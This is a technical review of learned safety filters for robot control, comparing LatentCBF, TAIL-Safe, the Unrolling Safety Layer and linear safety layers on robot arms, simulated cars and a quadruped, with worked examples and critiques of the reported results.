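The arm has one camera on its wrist, and a second camera views the scene from outside. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. The task policy is a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by starting with random ones and removing noise step by step. It learned from 215 demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm. Some show grasps at the open end of the bag, which keep the candy inside. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately included others with grasps at the closed end, which can spill the candy, so the policy learned both a safe and an unsafe way to do the task.

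LatentCBF builds on a switching filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tested on the same task in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A world model compresses the camera images into a latent state z and predicts how an action changes it. People label recorded images as failed or not failed, and a classifier trained on these labels serves as the margin function g(z). The critic and the fallback policy then learn from the discounted target of the first section, with z in place of x. They train on transitions predicted by the world model, so this stage causes no real spills. At runtime, the filter predicts the next latent state under the task action and executes that action if V at the predicted state is above a threshold. Otherwise it executes the fallback action.

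This filter can keep the candy in the bag, but the only action it can substitute is the fallback, which can stop the arm from lifting the bag at all. LatentCBF instead searches for a safe action close to the one the task policy proposed.

Both filters depend on what the world model's encoder preserves when it turns images into z. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same z, any filter that uses only z and the action is wrong about one of them. To estimate how often this matters, they group similar latent states and actions into cells and measure the share of safe transitions that fall in the same cell as an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe transition must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. In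 a navigation task, the share was lowest for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. LatentCBF uses the world model's latent state, which was trained to predict future images, not to preserve what matters for safety.

### From candidates to one action

At every time step, LatentCBF goes through four steps:

1. Encode the current images into z, and take V(z) to be the critic's score for the fallback action.
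2. Generate candidate actions from the task action, the fallback action and mixtures of the two.
3. Score each candidate with the critic and keep those for which Q(z,u) - ε ≥ κ(V(z) - ε).
4. Execute the remaining candidate closest to the task action, or the fallback action if no candidate remains.

As before, κ is the fraction of the safety value that one action has to preserve. The small positive number ε is a margin for errors in the critic. Subtracting ε from both sides is the remedy the previous section described for a critic that overestimates every value.

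Suppose the car 2 m from the wall uses this filter with κ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. Since V is 0.875, an action needs a Q of at least 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.675 = 0.5375, so the car has to brake at 0.508 or harder. If the filter tests 25 evenly spaced accelerations between -1 and 1, the gentlest braking that qualifies is 0.583. The coarse grid makes the car brake slightly harder than necessary, but the filter still rejects any action that fails the test.

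The margin ε also creates states in which no action passes. Rearranged, the constraint is

Q(z,u) ≥ κV(z) + (1 - κ)ε.

The critic's best action has Q = V, so it exceeds this requirement by

V - κV - (1 - κ)ε = (1 - κ)(V - ε).

Since κ is below 1, this difference is negative whenever V is below ε. Even the best action then fails the constraint, so the filter runs the fallback. For example, if the car's V were 0.15, the constraint would require a Q of 0.175.

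In such a state LatentCBF behaves like a switching filter, although failure may still be avoidable. With an exact critic, a system that starts with V above ε never gets there, because each accepted action keeps the next value above ε as well. A value between 0 and ε therefore suggests that the critic or the world model has made an error, and handing control to the fallback is a reasonable response. (With a learned critic, V is only the score of the fallback network's action. If some candidate scores higher than that, it can still pass.)

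### Why a classifier makes the critic flat

The original filter's classifier is trained with a loss that penalizes only scores below 0.75 for safe states and scores above -0.75 for failed states. Beyond those thresholds, the loss doesn't train the network to distinguish a bag that is about to tip from one lying flat on the table.

Suppose the car's margin were +1 at every distance from the wall and -1 after a collision. Ignoring the discount, every state from which the car can still stop would have V = 1, and every other state would have V = -1. Q would be 1 for any acceleration above -0.14 and -1 for any below it. Both Q ≥ V/2 and Q ≥ 0.9V would then allow every acceleration above -0.14. The fraction κ would no longer have any effect, and the filter would behave like the one in the previous section that only required Q ≥ 0.

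A margin that grows with the distance from failure would avoid this, but people can't easily label images with such distances. Nakamura and colleagues keep the failed and not-failed labels and change the loss. They borrow a technique from Wasserstein generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to tell real images from generated ones while a penalty limits how steep its output can be. The new loss has three parts:

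- The first pushes the average margin of safe states up and that of failed states down.
- The second is the gradient penalty, (|∇g(ẑ)| - β)², where ẑ is a random point on the straight line between a safe and a failed latent state. It pulls the slope of the margin toward a chosen value β.
- The third penalizes a margin with the wrong sign. The other two depend only on differences, so without it the zero level could end up anywhere.

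On the simulated car described below, the largest change in the margin between consecutive steps fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. The margin classified states slightly better overall, but the share of states it wrongly labelled safe rose from 0.63 to 1.0 percent.

A steady slope helps only if distance in the latent space is related to distance from failure. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) define the margin by how similar the latent state is to that of an image showing the failure to avoid. They found that the world model's latent states often gave a poor measure of similarity, so they trained another network to rearrange them, a step that LatentCBF doesn't include.

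Nakamura and colleagues support the gradient penalty with a bound on the steepness of V. Let L_g and L_V be the steepest slopes of the margin and the value (their Lipschitz constants). Let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states if the system takes the same action in both. If the present margin determines the value, V can change no faster than g. Otherwise, the discounted Bellman equation gives

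L_V ≤ (1 - γ)L_g + γL_f L_V.

Solving for L_V and combining the two cases gives

L_V ≤ L_g · max{ 1, (1 - γ)/(1 - γL_f) }, provided that γL_f < 1.

With γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, for example, V can be at most about 1.8 times as steep as the margin.

The condition is hard to meet. For the car near the wall, with distance in metres, speed in metres per second and half-second steps, L_f is about 1.28, so γ would have to be below 0.78. The first section showed that the critic accepts a fatal action even at γ = 0.8. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a world model's latent space, and that contact between objects can make the bound weak. Because it is only an upper bound, it shows that a gentle margin prevents a steep value, but not that a steep margin must cause one. The experiments are better evidence for the penalty.

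### Actions the fallback policy never takes

The second fault is in the critic's training data, and a perfect margin would not fix it. The critic normally learns from transitions produced by the fallback policy. A fallback that avoids spills may never grasp the bag, so the critic would have little data for predicting what happens when the arm drags the bag across the table. A switching filter uses the critic only to detect dangerous proposals, but LatentCBF also uses it to rank many actions close to the proposal, where the critic has the least data.

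LatentCBF therefore uses training data from both the task policy and the fallback, with each equally likely to control a whole practice run. Each run starts from a recorded image and lasts only eight steps because the world model's predictions get worse over longer runs. Each stored transition also includes the next action u′, chosen by the same policy, and the critic's target uses the Q-value of u′.

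Training the critic on transitions from both the fallback and the task policy changes which future behavior its values reflect. The target for a fallback transition is based on the system continuing to behave as safely as it can. The target for a task-policy transition is based on the task policy staying in control, so the filter may intervene earlier than necessary. The critic is also tied to that one task policy, which must be available during training and must not change.

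Nakamura and colleagues tested the mixed data by having the real arm grasp the closed end of the bag and follow a fixed diagonal path upward, which always spilled the candy. A switching filter prevented most movement in any direction. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and let the arm slide the bag along the table. A version whose critic learned only from the fallback's transitions moved erratically and spilled candy in 20 percent of trials.

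### Smaller corrections on a simulated car

The simulated car moves at constant speed, and the controller sets only its turn rate, between -2 and 2. The car has to get past two round obstacles with a narrow gap between them. The filter receives a camera image and the car's heading and scores 27 candidates: 25 evenly spaced turn rates, the task action and the fallback action. Without a filter, the car avoided a collision in 41 percent of runs.

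The table gives the average override, which is the difference between the executed action and the task action at the steps where the filter changed the task action. It also gives the share of 100 runs without a collision.

| Filter | Override, classifier margin | Safe runs | Override, smoothed margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.5 | 97% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Q-constraint, κ = 0.7 | 1.3 | 96% | 1.3 | 100% |
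| Q-constraint, κ = 0.95 | 1.3 | 97% | 1.1 | 100% |

Nakamura and colleagues report that LatentCBF makes overrides 45 percent smaller, at 1.1 compared with 2.0 for the switching filter that uses the same smoothed critic. But smoothing had increased the switching filter's overrides from 1.5 to 2.0, perhaps because steering harder gains the fallback little when the critic is flat. Compared with the original switching filter, the reduction is 27 percent. Compared with the constrained filter without smoothing, at 1.3, it is about 15 percent, and this comparison isolates the effect of the gradient penalty. With κ = 0.7, the penalty made no difference to the average override.

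The overrides also varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 1. The average covers only the steps where the filter intervened, so a filter can lower it by making many small corrections instead of a few large ones. The racing drivers' Q-constraint filter did this, but Nakamura and colleagues don't report how often each filter intervened on the simulated car.

The table supports the explanation of flat critics. With the classifier margin, changing κ from 0.7 to 0.95 left the average override at 1.3, as expected from the wall example, but κ had an effect with the smoothed margin. The filters differed in safety by at most four runs in a hundred, which is too small a difference to rank them.

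In *Sim2CBF*, Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested LatentCBF on a similar car. With the filter, the car got past the obstacles safely in all 100 runs, compared with 45 percent of runs without a filter, and the average correction was the smallest of the five filters they compared. They then replaced the two obstacles with one in the middle and retrained the world model and the margin function, but not the critic. The success rate fell to 11 percent, probably because the critic had learned that the middle was the safe way through.

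### Sixty lifts with each filter

For the main test on the arm, Nakamura and colleagues chose three starting positions of the gripper and the bag. The task policy consistently acts unsafely from the first and safely from the second. From the third, it sometimes chooses a safe grasp and sometimes an unsafe one. They ran 20 trials from each position with each filter. A trial counts as a stall if the arm spills nothing but doesn't lift the bag. Each cell lists success, stall and spill in percent.

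| Filter | Unsafe start | Safe start | Mixed start | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 / 85 | 38 / 0 / 62 |
| Switching, smoothed margin | 10 / 90 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 95 / 0 | 38 / 62 / 0 |
| Q-constraint, classifier margin | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 85 / 0 | 38 / 62 / 0 |
| LatentCBF | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 80 / 20 / 0 |

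None of the filters let the arm spill any candy. The switching filter turned nearly every spill into a stall, so the arm completed no more lifts than it did without a filter. LatentCBF raised the success rate to 80 percent and reduced stalls to 20 percent. It had 25 more successes than the switching filter, 18 of them from the first starting position, where the arm lifted the bag safely every time.

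The gradient penalty mattered much more here than on the simulated car. Without it, the Q-constraint did no better than switching, even though it could choose an action close to the proposal. With a flat critic, the filter probably let the arm continue toward the bad grasp until only the fallback was left. With the smoothed critic, the filter could choose slightly safer movements earlier, when the task policy could still reach a safe grasp.

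From the third position, LatentCBF still stalled in 12 of 20 trials. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes moved the arm into situations that the demonstrations did not cover, where the diffusion policy could not continue the task. A better critic would not fix this, because the policy would still lack demonstrations of those situations.

The arm spilled nothing from the safe start even without a filter, so those 20 trials provide little evidence about preventing spills. That leaves 40 informative trials per filter. If they are independent, 40 trials without a spill rule out only spill rates above about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

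### Nineteen lines through seven dimensions

Twenty-five values cover the simulated car's single control. The arm's gripper moves in six dimensions, and 25 values in each would give about 244 million combinations. LatentCBF scores 7,600 candidates in about 10 ms, because the critic doesn't need a prediction from the world model. At that rate, scoring every combination would take about five minutes per action.

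Nakamura and colleagues instead place 400 candidates on each of 19 straight lines. One line runs from the task action to the fallback action in all six dimensions, much like the line the racing filter searched. Other lines change only the translation, only the rotation or only one axis, and keep the task policy's values for the rest. Some reduce a movement to zero instead of moving it toward the fallback. Another group starts at the fallback action and changes one axis at a time. The last three lines each vary one axis over the range common in the training data.

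These lines reflect what the designers know about the task. One of them reduces the vertical movement to zero and leaves the rest of the task policy's action unchanged, which is the correction the arm needed when it slid the bag instead of lifting it. But if safety requires a little less lift and a lot more sideways movement, the best correction may not be on any of the lines, and the filter will return a larger correction. The candidates always include the fallback action, so the filter always finds an action that passes as long as V is at least ε.

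Adding candidates without improving the critic can make a sampling filter less safe because, as with the racing filter, there are more chances of picking an unsafe action that the critic overrates. This may also explain the arm's erratic movements without mixed training data.

A filter can also draw its candidates at random. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests this on simulated arms with three- or seven-dimensional actions. The fallback policy is random, so the filter draws several actions from it and adds noisy copies of the task action. It keeps the candidates with Q of at least ε and executes the one closest to the task action. This worked better overall than executing the first action drawn from the fallback. With camera input, the arm still hit a forbidden object in 46 percent of grasping runs and 72 percent of wiping runs, compared with 76 and 84 percent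 without a filter.

Knoedler and colleagues object that sampling depends heavily on how the designer chooses the candidates and scales poorly with the number of controls. Their method scores only a few actions, nine in an experiment with a real arm, by simulating a backup policy instead of using a learned Q. It estimates the constraint between those actions by linear interpolation, so choosing the best mixture of them is a quadratic program. For the car near the wall, suppose the filter has scored only the accelerations -1, 0 and 1 and requires Q ≥ V/2. Picking the best of the three would mean full braking. Interpolating between 0 and 1 gives 0.417, close to the exact answer of 0.378, and the error is on the safe side because the car's Q curves downward.

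The same method can fail with the classifier margin. Q then jumps from -1 to 1 at u = -0.14, but a line between the samples at u = -1 and u = 0 reaches 0.5 at u = -0.25. The filter would accept that acceleration, and the car would hit the wall. To guard against interpolation errors, Knoedler and colleagues mix the result with the backup policy's action, giving the backup more weight as the system nears the edge of the safe set. On their simulated car, this raised the rate of safe success from 78 to 95 percent, but it also raised the average correction from 0.27 to 0.67.

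## TAIL-Safe: following the critic's gradient to a safer action

LatentCBF can score only a tiny part of the arm's action space, so its designers have to guess where good corrections lie. But the gradient of the critic's Q with respect to the action shows how to change all the controls at once to raise Q fastest. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses this gradient to correct a robot arm that learned its tasks by imitation.

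In one task the arm picks a particular candy out of clutter, and in the other it moves an object into a bowl. A person guided the arm through each task 45 times. The arm learned a flow-matching policy from these demonstrations. Like a diffusion policy, it generates an action by gradually transforming random numbers. Such policies often fail when an object is a few centimetres from where it was in the demonstrations.

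### Up to ten steps uphill

The filter checks an action twenty times a second. If the proposal has Q ≥ 0, the arm executes it. Otherwise the filter repeats the update

u ← clip( u + 0.05 ∇Q / |∇Q| ),

where ∇Q is the gradient with respect to the action and "clip" keeps each control within the robot's limits. Dividing by |∇Q| gives every step the same length, however steep or flat the critic is. The filter stops when Q reaches zero or after ten steps, and on average it needed 2.3.

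This procedure starts at the proposal, stops early, and can't change the action by more than 0.5 in total, so it stays close to the proposal even though it doesn't look for the nearest acceptable action. Suppose the car 2 m from the wall uses the filter with its exact Q. A proposal of u = -0.5 has a Q of -0.344, and eight steps bring it to -0.1, where Q is 0.036. A proposal of u = -1 reaches only -0.5 after ten steps, which is still unsafe. The paper specifies no fallback action for this case.

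In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) instead solved a quadratic program for a similar arm. They assumed that the action directly sets the arm's velocity, so they needed only the gradient of a function of the state to build the constraint. TAIL-Safe drops this assumption and learns the action's effect as part of Q.

### A critic that assumes the policy carries on

Failure here means failing the task, whether or not anything breaks. The margin combines three scores: how visible the object is to the camera, how closely the image resembles the demonstrations, and how near the gripper is to a good grasp. A small network called WeightNet weights the scores differently in each phase of the task, because the gripper inevitably hides the object while grasping it.

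To collect failures without risk, Ahmed and Begum built a simulator from 100 photographs with Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as many small coloured blobs. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and added noise, and about 40 percent of the runs failed. The critic's targets work backward from the end of each run:

y = min{ g(x,u), γy′ }.

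Here y′ is the target for the next step, γ is 0.99, and the final target is +1 after a success and -1 after a failure. As in the method of El-Hajj and colleagues, discounting doesn't change the target's sign, so every step of a failed run gets a negative target.

Since the targets come from the policy's own runs, Q evaluates taking u and then following the imitation policy. If the critic is exact, an action with Q ≥ 0 leads to a state where the policy's own proposal also has Q ≥ 0, and the same holds at each later step. One correction is then enough for the rest of the run, unless something disturbs the arm again.

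However, the filter depends on how good the policy is. Suppose the car's policy always proposes u = -1. Whatever the car does for the first half second, the policy then drives it into the wall, so Q is negative for every action and the gradient steps can't find an acceptable one. A filter that corrected the policy at every step could easily keep the car safe.

*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the value of a fixed policy, but then treats the filtered controller as a new policy, learns its value and repeats. On the double integrator, two rounds produced a set that nearly covered the largest possible one. Its filter is a quadratic program and needs the equations of motion. TAIL-Safe learns its critic only once, for the unfiltered policy.

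### A hill around each successful action

Matching the targets doesn't ensure a useful gradient, so Ahmed and Begum also shape the critic in two ways. They normalize the weights of every layer to keep the Lipschitz constant of Q at or below 2.5. The steepest slope they measured in 10,000 samples was 2.31. The 2.5 bound prevents sudden jumps in Q but still allows Q to be flat.

They therefore add a second loss. It takes an action u* from a successful run, draws a random action u within 0.1 of it in each control, and penalizes

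max{ 0, Q(x,u) - (1 - α|u - u*|) }.

The term in the inner brackets is a cone with its tip at u*. The loss only lowers Q, and only where Q is above the cone. The ordinary targets raise Q at the recorded action, and the combination is meant to form a hill. In the published plots, Q is about 0.3 at the successful action and falls to around -0.9 within the plotted 10 cm in each direction.

Climbing such a hill leads back toward an action that worked before, which isn't always safer. The loss lowers Q on all sides of u*, without evidence that the actions there fail. Suppose the car's successful runs all braked at u = 0.5, and the critic has a hill there of height 0.3 and slope 2. Q is then negative outside the range 0.35 to 0.65. If the task policy proposes full braking, which is the safest action, the filter reduces it to 0.65.

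Ahmed and Begum want the arm to perform the task as people demonstrated it, so returning to familiar actions is partly the aim. This should work well in states close to those of successful runs. But the loss applies only at those states, so elsewhere the gradient depends on how the network generalizes. Comparing TAIL-Safe with a filter that simply moved the proposal toward the nearest successful action would show how much Q adds, but the paper doesn't include this test.

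### The critic as its own judge

Ahmed and Begum tested the shaping by starting the ascent from 200 unsafe states with three versions of the critic. They allowed up to 200 steps of size 0.2.

| Critic | Recovered | Mean gradient | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 20% | 0.036 | 170 |
| Lipschitz bound | 35% | 0.041 | 67 |
| Lipschitz bound and hill loss | 100% | 0.802 | 2 |

The hill loss made most of the difference. (On their project page, Ahmed and Begum give 20 percent, not 35, for the critic without it.) All steps have the same length, even where the critic is flat, so 170 steps of 0.2 add up to a path of 34 units. If each of the arm's eight controls ranges from -1 to 1, the longest straight line through the action space is 5.7 units, so the search must have wandered or pushed against the limits.

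The test also allowed much larger changes to an action than the filter on the robot, which can move an action by at most 0.5 in total. Two of the test's steps of 0.2 equal eight of the robot's ten steps, so even the best critic has little margin if the robot meets states as bad as those in the test.

A second comparison used a barrier network with the same architecture as the critic, trained only to classify recorded steps as safe or unsafe. It separated the two classes almost as well as the TAIL-Safe critic. But 97.4 percent of its gradients in the unsafe region were close to zero (below 0.01), compared with 1.1 percent for TAIL-Safe. Gradient ascent recovered 6.9 percent of the actions with the barrier network and all of them with the TAIL-Safe critic.

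Ahmed and Begum count an action as recovered if an "oracle" Q rates it above zero. An appendix refers to "our oracle Q", and the paper describes no separate oracle, so the oracle is apparently the TAIL-Safe critic itself. If so, TAIL-Safe's 100 percent recovery rate is nearly automatic, because the ascent continues until that same critic's value reaches zero. The classifier's actions are also scored by this critic, which the classifier was not trained to match. Its low score may come from flat gradients, gradients in the wrong direction or disagreement between the two networks. A small gradient in the right direction would have worked, because the filter normalizes its length.

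### When a step uphill goes down

The paper uses the Lipschitz bound on Q to claim that each step raises Q by a guaranteed amount wherever the gradient isn't zero, but that bound alone is not enough. Suppose Q has a peak of 0.01 at u = 0.02 and falls with a slope of 1 on both sides, so that actions between 0.01 and 0.03 are acceptable. From u = 0, where Q is -0.01, a step of 0.05 jumps over the peak to a point where Q is -0.02. The next step leads back to u = 0, and the filter alternates between these two unacceptable actions until it runs out of steps.

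The proof relies on the inequality

Q(u + Δ) ≥ Q(u) + ∇Q·Δ - (M/2)|Δ|²,

where Δ is the step and M limits how fast the gradient itself changes. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) both derive the usual guarantee for gradient methods from this smoothness condition. Ahmed and Begum instead insert the bound on the slope of Q, which is a different quantity. For a step of length η along the gradient, the correct guarantee is a gain of at least

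η|∇Q| - Mη²/2,

which is positive only if η is less than 2|∇Q|/M.

The TAIL-Safe network is built from smooth functions, so some finite M exists, but the paper doesn't calculate it. If M were 2.5, a step of 0.05 would certainly help wherever the gradient exceeds 0.0625, and the final critic's average gradient is far above that. With the ablation's steps of 0.2, the gradient would have to exceed 0.25. The two weaker critics' gradients average only 0.036 and 0.041, so overshooting could explain their long paths.

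### Peaks in the wrong place

Even if every step raises Q, the ascent can end at a local maximum where Q is still negative. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar, with a gap on the left that is slightly too narrow and plenty of room on the right. Q then has a low peak for steering left and a high one for steering right. If the task policy proposes steering slightly left, the ascent ends at the low peak, even though steering right would be safer.

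*Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) plots such landscapes for simulated pendulums and a one-legged robot, where certain ranges of actions are unsafe. Its critics measure reward, but the geometry is the same. Networks trained by gradient ascent got stuck on the lower peaks, so the method trains several networks and picks the action with the highest Q. A filter could similarly start from several actions, whereas TAIL-Safe starts only from the proposed one.

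A high peak may also be an error in the critic. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using a reward critic's gradient on simulated manipulation tasks. The method that reached the highest Q-values performed poorly because its actions were the least like those in the training data and the critic overrated them. Taking gradient steps on a finished action, as TAIL-Safe does, also worked less well than guiding the policy while it generated the action.

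Choosing among sampled actions is not necessarily safer than following the critic's gradient. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), picking the highest-scoring of many sampled actions failed on all four groups of robot tasks, while gradient corrections with the same critic worked. As the number of samples grew, the chosen action's predicted advantage rose but the success rate collapsed. The gradient corrections stayed closer to actions in the critic's training data.

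TAIL-Safe limits this problem by taking few steps and stopping as soon as Q reaches zero, but stopping at zero leaves almost no buffer. The last rejected action has a negative Q, and one step can raise Q by at most 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. Every corrected action therefore has a Q between 0 and 0.125, so any of them is unsafe if the critic overestimates its Q by 0.125. A higher threshold would add a buffer here too.

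In the paper's tests, the critic classified unsafe actions as safe at a rate of 0.84 percent. Those tests used recorded actions, and gradient ascent may reach errors more often because it moves toward high scores. The tests may also not be independent of the training data, because the paper gives the same figures for WeightNet's training set and the ablation set (270 runs, with 152 successes and 118 failures).

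### Every trial a success

Ahmed and Begum then tested the whole system with objects displaced by up to 5 cm and rotated by up to 30 degrees.

| Task | Trials per condition | Success without filter | Success with filter | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy, simulator | 200 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Pick-and-place, simulator | 200 | 23.3% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Candy, real arm | 50 | 25.0% | 100% | 0.80 |
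| Pick-and-place, real arm | 50 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.85 |

The improvement is very large, and unlike the recovery test result, it isn't measured with the critic. Fewer than one correction per run also fits a critic built on the assumption that the policy can finish the task alone.

Some of the numbers are inconsistent, however. A success rate of 25.0 percent in 50 trials would mean 12.5 successes, and 23.3 percent of 200 trials is 46.6. In the simulated candy task, an average of 0.63 corrections per run means that the policy completed at least 37 percent of the runs without any correction, yet it succeeded in only 20 percent of the runs without the filter. With 200 trials in each condition, chance is unlikely to explain this gap. The unfiltered runs may have started from harder positions, in which case the filter accounts for less of the improvement.

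The simulator models how the scene looks and how the arm moves, but not friction or contact forces. Of the grasps that failed on the real arm, 8 percent had succeeded in the simulator. A critic trained there will tend to score grasps too high, and the filter has little protection against this error because it leaves almost no buffer above zero. The critic is also unreliable for displacements larger than those in the tests.

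It is also unclear how early the filter reacts. The main text reports a warning 410 ms before failure, or about eight control steps, but an appendix reports 23 ms, which is less than one control step and would leave no time for a correction to take effect.

### The Unrolling Safety Layer

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2022) introduced repeated gradient correction before TAIL-Safe, under the name Unrolling Safety Layer. Its critic estimates the discounted number of future violations, so low values are safe. The filter follows the gradient to lower the estimate until it is at most 0.1 or the filter has taken 20 steps. Each step changes any control by at most 0.05. Like TAIL-Safe's critic, this one assumes that the uncorrected policy chooses all later actions.

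The main difference is that the task policy also learns to avoid violations. Its training loss adds a penalty whenever the critic's estimate for its action exceeds 0.1, so the correction usually starts near a safe action. Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a four-legged robot with a speed limit and a quadrotor that had to stay near a circular path. The table shows the share of time steps with a violation.

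| Version | Speed limit | Quadrotor path |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 95.34% | 24.20% |
| Gradient correction only | 38.87% | 0.62% |
| Penalty in training only | 5.05% | 0.49% |
| Both | 0.63% | 0.09% |

Correction alone worked for the quadrotor but not for the running robot, whose unconstrained policy proposed actions far from any safe one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient steps starting from such actions may not reach even a local optimum. TAIL-Safe also corrects a policy it cannot retrain, so it depends on that policy already being close to succeeding.

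The repeated steps take time. The Unrolling Safety Layer needed 2.5 ms per action, about five times as long as the policy alone, while a filter that makes a single linear correction needed 0.8 ms.

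## A quadruped shield that corrects the action in one linear step

TAIL-Safe takes short steps of fixed length and checks the critic after each one. A filter can instead calculate how long a single step has to be. If the safety score changes linearly with the action, one formula gives the smallest sufficient correction. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a filter, called a safety layer. Ju, Peters and Arenz later applied the idea to a critic that predicts whether a four-legged robot is about to fall.

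### The Safety Layer

The Safety Layer monitors physical quantities that must stay within limits, such as a robot's distance from a wall. For each margin g(x), a small network outputs coefficients w(x), one per actuator, and the filter predicts the margin at the next state as

g(x′) ≈ g(x) + w(x)·u.

If the predicted margin is below a chosen buffer, the filter corrects the action with the same one-constraint formula as the barrier-function QP. If there are several limits, the formula corrects for only one, which is exact if at most one matters at a time. For places such as corners, Dalal and colleagues suggest using the smallest of several distances as the margin.

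They had first tried a general network that took the state and the action as inputs, and used gradient descent to correct the action. This produced safe actions but needed many calculations for each one. The step size was hard to choose because the gradient's entries differed by orders of magnitude between actuators. The descent could also end in a local minimum, and every constraint added a penalty weight to tune. The linear model avoids all four problems.

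Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball whose velocity the controller sets and two with a spaceship driven by thrusters. They first trained the coefficients on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and these episodes could end in violations. In the ten training runs per task that followed, the task policy never violated a constraint, while penalties in the reward did not prevent violations. When each pretraining episode repeated one random action, the network's predictions became more accurate but the filter became less safe.

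The layer checks only one step ahead. For the car 2 m from the wall, the distance after half a second is 1.25 + 0.125u, so even full acceleration leaves 1.125 m, which satisfies any ordinary buffer. The linear model also lacks a constant term for motion that doesn't depend on the action. Trained on accelerations drawn evenly from -1 to 1, it would learn w = 0.125 and predict a distance of 1.875 m after full acceleration instead of 1.125 m. This weakness doesn't show in the ball tasks because the action sets the velocity directly. In the spaceship tasks, a buffer of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1 was enough to allow for inertia.

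Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the Unrolling Safety Layer, found the linear version much less reliable on their six tasks, where it violated constraints in 2.6 to 18.8 percent of time steps. With the speed-limited robot, the rate was 12.7 percent, about twenty times that of their own method. They attribute the violations to the short look-ahead and to errors in the linear approximation. However, Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for quantities that change smoothly. Zhang and colleagues used a cost signal that was 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise, which gives a linear model little to learn from because it does not change as a violation approaches.

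### Predicting a fall half a second ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps the linear correction but replaces the physical quantity with a learned prediction. Its critic estimates the probability that the robot will get through the next H steps without falling or otherwise ending the episode. After each simulated run, a state is labeled 1 if the robot lasted another H steps and 0 otherwise. Training the critic as a classifier on these labels requires no margin function.

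Like TAIL-Safe's targets, these labels describe what happened under the policy in control. They also exclude everything beyond the horizon. If the car accelerates for half a second and then brakes fully, it hits the wall after about 1.2 s. A critic with a half-second horizon would label the current state safe, and by the time it could predict the collision, the car could no longer stop. The horizon must therefore be longer than the time the system takes to recover.

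Ju and colleagues make three additions to the critic's training. An unsafe label's weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each step until the fall. A second loss penalizes the score for dropping too quickly along safe runs or rising too quickly along unsafe ones, and a third penalizes steep gradients. They also draw four unsafe samples for every safe one, so that the critic can still predict rare falls as the policy improves. This probably makes the critic overestimate the risk of a fall, because falls are much rarer in use than in its training data.

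They train five critics and combine their predictions with conditional value at risk, the average of the worst part of a distribution. Here that part is the worst 40 percent, or the two lowest predictions. If the predictions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 0.55 instead of the mean, 0.7.

### One step along the tangent

Write h(x) for the score of the present state and q(u) for the predicted score after action u. The filter requires

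q(u) - 0.5 ≥ ½ (h(x) - 0.5).

This is the Q-constraint with κ = 0.5, measured from a threshold of 0.5 instead of zero. Since q is a neural network, the filter replaces it with its tangent at the task policy's action:

q(u) ≈ q(u_task) + a·(u - u_task),

where a is the gradient of q with respect to the action. Let s be the shortfall, the amount by which q(u_task) misses the required score. If s is positive, the smallest change that closes the gap on the tangent is

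u = u_task + s a / |a|².

In the car example, the proposal u = -1 has a Q of -0.875, and the slope of Q there is 1.125. To reach Q = 0, the formula adds 0.875/1.125 = 0.778 and outputs u = -0.222. Because the tangent only approximates Q, the true Q at that action is -0.076, and the car still hits the wall even if it brakes fully afterwards.

The car's Q is concave, so its tangents never lie below it. The filter's linear estimate of the gain is therefore too large, and one step always falls short. A second step nearly closes the gap. At u = -0.222 the slope is 0.931, and the same formula gives u = -0.141, where Q is -0.0008, less than a millimetre short.

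The error grows with the square of the correction. For the car, it is 0.125 times the squared change in u, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Requirement | Action after one step | True Q | Shortfall left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | Q ≥ 0 | -0.222 | -0.076 | 0.076 |
| -0.5 | Q ≥ 0 | -0.156 | -0.015 | 0.015 |
| -1 | Q ≥ V/2 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.170 |

With the stricter requirement, the correction misses its target by more, but the car stays safe because the target was well above zero. The threshold of 0.5 and the factor of ½ in the quadruped's filter provide the same kind of room for error.

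Ju and colleagues also try to keep the corrections small. They leave the filter active while the task policy learns and add an anticipation loss to the policy's loss, which penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the filter's output. A policy trained this way proposes actions that need smaller corrections, for which the tangent is more accurate.

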